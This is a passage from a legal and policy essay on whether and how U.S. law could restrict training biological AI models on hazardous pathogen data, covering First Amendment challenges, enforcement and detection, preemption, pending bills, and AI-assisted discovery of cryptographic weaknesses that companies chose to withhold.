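The developer would answer that Congress chose the list by subject and singled out one group of users, as Vermont did. If the data were public, the developer could add that the law would achieve little, because retraining a filtered model on them is cheap. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government would struggle to show that the ban directly and materially reduced the danger. It could reply that some attackers lack the skill to retrain a model, but it would need evidence of how many.

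The ban would be much easier to defend if the data had never been public, because outsiders could not add the data back. The ban would then mainly bind approved users, who could accept it as a condition of access. A court could treat the dispute as one about a broken agreement, so it might never have to decide whether training is speech.

A ban that applied to every kind of model would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than one limited to biological models. The maker of a chatbot could argue that the government was dictating which scientific papers its readers could learn about. That argument would help the maker of a protein model less, though an academic developer could rely on Ram's theory that the law targets the production of knowledge.

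#### A ban on releasing dangerous weights

This rule would let developers choose their training data and would apply only if a test found that the finished model could do something specific and dangerous. The government's best argument is that it regulates what the model file can do, as measured by the test, regardless of the file's content or the data used to train it. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow the government to require approval before release, even if the First Amendment protects models, as long as developers get fair procedures.

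The developer would argue that the rule is a licensing system for speech, and Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that courts might treat licensing as a prior restraint. For a language model, the test may also be hard to separate from content. If examiners fail the model for giving good answers to questions about weapons, the capability they measure is the ability to convey information. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to any law that directly restricts the release of such a model.

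A biological model is an easier case for the government because examiners can measure how well it predicts or designs sequences without judging any statement it generates. The developer could also keep offering the model on its own servers and check who uses it. That would help the government show that the law leaves other ways to share the model's benefits. The government could not make that argument for a ban on training the model.

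## Could such a rule be written and enforced?

A narrow rule, limited to data that have never been public, would have the best chance in court. Congress would still have to define those data clearly enough for a virologist to follow the rule, and an agency would have to check whether developers complied. Lawmakers have barely started on either task, and several recent bills on AI and biology would make data easier to train on.

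### How to mark the data

The simplest method is to list pathogens, as the Federal Select Agent Program does to regulate who may hold certain dangerous agents and toxins. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), no overarching federal biosafety law has enforceable penalties beyond those in this program. A scientist can check a list in a minute, but a list misses whatever its writers did not think of, as the older research policies missed mousepox and horsepox.

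Defining the restricted data by subject, such as measurements of how human viruses evade immunity, covers a new virus from the day someone discovers it, but also covers a lot of harmless data. The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families in the protein-model experiments, so a rule that treated all families alike would restrict some data for little benefit.

The most precise method is to measure how the data affect a model. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biology and AI published in August 2026, argues for "function over form", meaning rules that identify dangerous capabilities instead of relying on static lists. For training data, this would mean comparing models trained with and without a dataset.

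Such a test has serious drawbacks as a legal definition. Nobody can run it until the data exist, and running it means building the model that the law is supposed to prevent. The result also applies only to the model tested, so a dataset that adds nothing today could matter to a larger model next year, or when combined with a second dataset. A small laboratory could not afford the test, and a scientist with finished measurements would have to wait for someone else to run it before posting them.

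The Belfer Center concedes that researchers do not fully know which types of data create which risks, and treats this as a reason for precaution. Precaution is fair for new data, but the uncertainty could last for decades, and restrictions with no end date would effectively be a ban.

A workable statute would probably combine two of these methods. Virus family and trait would determine which new data a laboratory must hold back at first. The agency would then have a fixed period to show that the data gave a model a dangerous ability, and the restriction would lapse if the agency could not show this. The government would therefore pay for the testing, and scientists would have a date to plan around.

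### What a list would tell an attacker

Attackers can learn what the government fears from any rule that scientists can follow. A rule that names virus families and broad traits reveals very little, since a virology student could guess most of it. But a catalog of individual datasets, ranked by how much each one improved a model in government tests, would show attackers which datasets to look for first.

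Congress could accidentally create a weak version of such a catalog. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026) would require the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish an inventory of biological datasets from federally funded biotechnology research and define which datasets are "artificial intelligence-ready". The director could deny that label to a dataset that otherwise met the definition. The bill gives no criteria for a denial, but biosecurity would be an obvious reason. An outsider could search the inventory for large, well-organized datasets that never received the label. A missing label would be only a weak clue, though, because most unlabeled datasets would lack it for ordinary reasons such as poor formatting.

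Keeping the list secret would bring back the problem with nuclear classification guides, because developers can't remove material that nobody will identify. One compromise would be a service that let developers submit digital fingerprints of their files, with the agency saying whether any matched a restricted dataset. This would catch accidental inclusion, but it would miss reformatted copies, whose fingerprints would be different. The agency would also have to vet the service's users, or attackers could use it to find out which of their own files were restricted.

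### Data that is already public

Today's biological models learn largely from public archives. The Belfer Center's survey describes the main sequence databases as mostly open and the main protein-structure databases as fully open. It cites a count of more than 1,700 biological databases, public and proprietary, as of 2019. GenBank, the main American sequence archive, exchanges its records daily with partners in Europe and Japan. If Congress ordered GenBank to delete a virus's sequence, copies would remain in the European and Japanese archives, which Congress does not control, and on the computers of people who had downloaded the sequence.

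Rivals also have copies of public data, and an American ban on training with it would not bind Chinese companies. China uses public data from around the world while keeping its own datasets isolated, according to a bill summary by Senator Todd Young's staff described in Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026). Chinese companies have trained strong biological models, including a protein model with 100 billion parameters.

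Restrictions that one organization imposes alone also tend to erode. At first, Google DeepMind offered AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, only through a web server. Scientists protested in an open letter, and within six months the company had released the code and let academic researchers request the weights. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has since launched a competitor.

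For these reasons a rule should probably leave existing public files alone. It is harder to decide how to treat improved versions of them. The Belfer Center reports that experts see the shortage of clean, accurately labeled data as a major bottleneck for biological AI. Suppose a team collects scattered measurements from 200 papers, corrects the errors and converts everything to one scale. Each number was already public, but the table may be far more useful for training than the papers were. A law could treat the table as new data, much as the classification rules let officials classify a revealing compilation. That would delay an attacker only until they had repeated the work, which AI agents are making quicker.

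New data can also come from abroad. The Belfer Center recommends that the Commerce Department consider export controls on some biological training data, and that Congress authorize federal review of foreign access to high-risk datasets. Both measures would cover American data going abroad, but they wouldn't stop an overseas laboratory from running the same experiment and posting its results, which an American developer could then download. A statute could forbid the developer to train on foreign data that would be restricted at home, but this would have the same weaknesses as other restrictions on public data.

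### How an authority would know

The easiest way to find out whether a developer has trained on forbidden data is to ask. The Belfer Center wants Congress to make developers of frontier models (the most advanced general ones) disclose the categories of biological data they used. California already requires developers to post general summaries of their training data. A regulator who saw a category such as "viral protein data" would know where to look, but not whether the training data included a restricted table. Many developers of biological models also document very little. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed about 370 of these models and found that fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications described any safeguards, such as data filtering.

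US President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to report on their training. The threshold for reporting was 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, compared with 10<sup>26</sup> for other models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Even the lower threshold would have missed the easiest violation, which is to fine-tune a protein model on the sequences left out of its training data. This takes so little computing that it would look like ordinary business to a cloud company.

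Auditors could search a developer's corpus for exact copies of restricted data and compare the developer's training logs with its computing bills. This would work fairly well against a large company with many employees and something to lose, but badly against a small group that kept a second corpus on a separate machine.

A regulator could also look for evidence in the finished model. Tu's test of Claude on protein sequences suggests that outsiders can detect bulk training on a broad type of data. It is harder to show that a model learned from one particular table, because it may have learned the same pattern from similar data elsewhere. An agency could plant a few false measurements in each restricted dataset and check whether a suspect model reproduced them. But a developer might remove the false entries when cleaning the data, and the model might not memorize those that remain.

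Synthetic data would make detection even harder. The Belfer Center notes that AI companies increasingly train on biological data generated by other models. An approved laboratory could train a model on restricted measurements, use it to score a million invented variants, and publish the scores. A second developer could then train on those scores without ever using the restricted file. A serious rule would therefore have to cover approved models' outputs as well as the original measurements, which would greatly expand its scope.

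All of these methods are weaker than monitoring the data. If restricted measurements stay on one secure system, its operator knows who used them and which models those users trained. Enforcers then mainly check a log of known users, and they need to do the difficult forensic work only after a leak.

### Who would decide

The proposals would put different agencies in charge. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board. The Belfer Center wants a central federal office for biological data and would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, regulate models. CAISI can currently test models only if developers agree. The bills before Congress would give some decisions to NIST and others to the Energy Department. If each body set its own tiers, a dataset could be restricted in one federal archive and open in another. The Belfer Center warns that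 tiers like these could restrict harmless data too much and dangerous data too little.

States could also act. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models liable for certain critical harms, including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The governor vetoed it. Critics had argued that national security was a matter for the federal government, and Zhang and Henderson think these critics may have been right about nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act already restricts it and, they say, has no savings clause (a provision that preserves state law). A court might therefore find that federal law occupies the subject so fully that states may not regulate it at all, which is called field preemption.

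This argument is strong against a state's own list of nuclear secrets, but less convincing against a liability law. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government had taken over the regulation of nuclear safety, but it let California block new reactors for economic reasons. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, it held that federal law did not bar punitive damages under state law against a company whose plutonium had contaminated a worker. A lawsuit against an AI developer after a disaster looks more like *Silkwood* than like a secrecy rule.

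The Atomic Energy Act would not preempt a state rule about virus data, because it does not cover biology. A new federal law is a greater risk to such a rule. In March 2026 the White House proposed legislation that would bar states from regulating AI development, which would likely include limiting training data. An earlier attempt failed when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a 2025 budget bill. The Belfer Center would accept preemption only if Congress adopted a federal standard at least as protective as the laws in California and New York. Those laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but they do not restrict what developers train on.

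### What lawmakers have proposed

In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed three bipartisan bills, which it said would help prevent AI models from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses (Reuters, *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA*, 2026). It also backed a provision of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would make leading AI companies hire independent safety evaluators. The table compares these measures with others from the United States and Europe.

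| Measure | Main effect | Would it limit training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Biological Data Act | Pools federally funded biological data behind a single entry point | Not for private developers, though access tiers could keep some users away from pooled data |
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act | Sets standards that make federally funded datasets usable for training | No, though NIST could deny a dataset the "AI-ready" label |
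| SCALE Biology Act | Creates a NIST program on biological measurement and standards | No |
| FRONTIER Act provision | Requires independent safety evaluations | No |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Requires screening of DNA orders and customers | No |
| Belfer Center recommendations | Tiered access, disclosure of data categories, a central data office, review of export controls | Partly, by limiting who can get the riskiest data |
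| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Requires risk assessment and documentation for the most powerful general models | No, though filtering is one way to comply |

Neither these measures nor the older bills that the Belfer Center lists would forbid a private developer to train on a particular kind of data. One of the older bills would have the government write a strategy for AI-related health threats, and another would have it assess terrorist uses of generative AI. A third, from 2023, would have ordered regular assessments of whether AI could help develop new pathogens, but nobody has reintroduced it in the current Congress. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any unfinished bills.

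OpenAI's description of the three bills it endorsed is generous. The House Science Committee's summary, *H.R. 8981, Standards and Calibration for American Leadership in Engineering Biology Act* (2026), says the SCALE Biology Act would make biological data more reliable and promote safe and secure biotechnology, but describes no control on data. The other two bills would mainly help people train biological models. Better data should help defenders develop vaccines and tests, so the bills may still improve security. But OpenAI also offers a model for the life sciences, which gives it a commercial reason to want better biological data. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's own request to Congress that month was for mandatory rules based on what models can do, with evaluation before release.

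The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks. A code of practice on how to comply asks developers to document where their training data came from and how they selected it. It lists filtering the data as an example of a safety measure, but developers can choose others. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that the code is voluntary and that existing requirements leave developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risk. The Act does not regulate biological models separately, so a protein model built for research may fall outside the strictest rules. A proposed EU Biotech Act would set up an advisory group to monitor biological models and issue alerts, which concerns the models more than the data.

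### Programs that pool data for AI

Governments are spending money to make scientific data easier to train on. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department to build a platform where researchers can train AI models on the government's large scientific datasets. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) would have a national laboratory run a portal to federally funded biological data, formatted for AI training, and open it to American researchers within five years. The bill authorizes up to $500 million.

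The portal works against data controls by making scattered biological data easier to find and use, but it could also become the secure system that controlled access needs. The bill requires tiered safeguards based on how sensitive the data are, as well as limits on access for adversarial countries and for countries that do not share data in return. If Congress later adopted Biosecurity Data Levels, the portal could enforce them for much federally funded data.

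As written, the bill focuses much more on foreign rivals than on lone attackers. It does not specify which data belong in the upper tiers. Its twelve-member advisory board would have four industry representatives but need include only one expert on biosecurity research. The bill also covers private data only if a company chooses to contribute them. Congress could fix the tiers now with a short amendment, but changing them after thousands of researchers had downloaded the data would achieve little.

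### Knowledge that AI produces

AI models can help discover hazardous knowledge, but rules about training data are based on the assumption that such knowledge starts with people and reaches models later. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, with the models' help. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

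Anthropic did not usually withhold results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with a model, neither of which affected any system in use. The company has not published a general test for when it will withhold a result, but the difference between this case and the one it withheld suggests that the test is whether the attack would work against something people rely on.

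The joint statement does not cite any law that required the companies to report the weaknesses or keep them secret, and it is hard to find one. Atomic energy law does not cover cryptography. The government could have imposed a patent secrecy order on a private discovery only if the company had sought a patent, and could have classified it under President Obama's order only if the government had gained control of the information. Export rules might have applied if a company had privately given an unpublished attack to a foreign researcher.

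The closest fit may be 18 U.S.C. 798, an espionage law that makes it a crime to disclose classified information about American or foreign government codes. It defines classified information as anything a federal agency has specifically designated for limited distribution on national security grounds, and does not mention who owns it. An agency might try to designate a private discovery this way, but it would have to explain how Obama's order allows this. The joint statement mentions no such designation.

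The newer AI rules didn't clearly apply either. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government early access to advanced models for a cybersecurity review. California and New York require developers to report serious safety incidents, but a discovery made during a company's own testing probably doesn't count as one. As far as the public record shows, the companies could lawfully have published everything or told nobody. If their models had instead produced a new bomb design, the born-secret doctrine could have covered it immediately.

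The companies' choice was probably right, because publishing a working attack before people could replace the vulnerable systems would have helped criminals more than defenders. But the arrangement had none of the safeguards courts expect when the government restricts speech. Two companies and some officials decided in private, without published criteria, a deadline or independent review. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings had unsettled markets that week, and outsiders had no way to check which warning was right.

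A limit on training data could hardly have prevented the discovery, because the weaknesses are mathematical and a developer would have had to remove much of mathematics from the corpus to keep a capable model from finding them. A limit could still help after the discovery. The companies' records of the attacks are scarce data, and if either company trained its next model on them, the knowledge would be in the weights of a product used by millions of people. The statement promises safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks but does not say whether the companies will keep these records out of training.

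Secrecy can only protect these systems temporarily, since other laboratories may find the same weaknesses. The companies quote the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Organizations can replace vulnerable cryptography, so this secret should matter less each year. A dangerous finding about a virus might have to stay secret until someone had developed a vaccine, because people cannot replace their immune systems.
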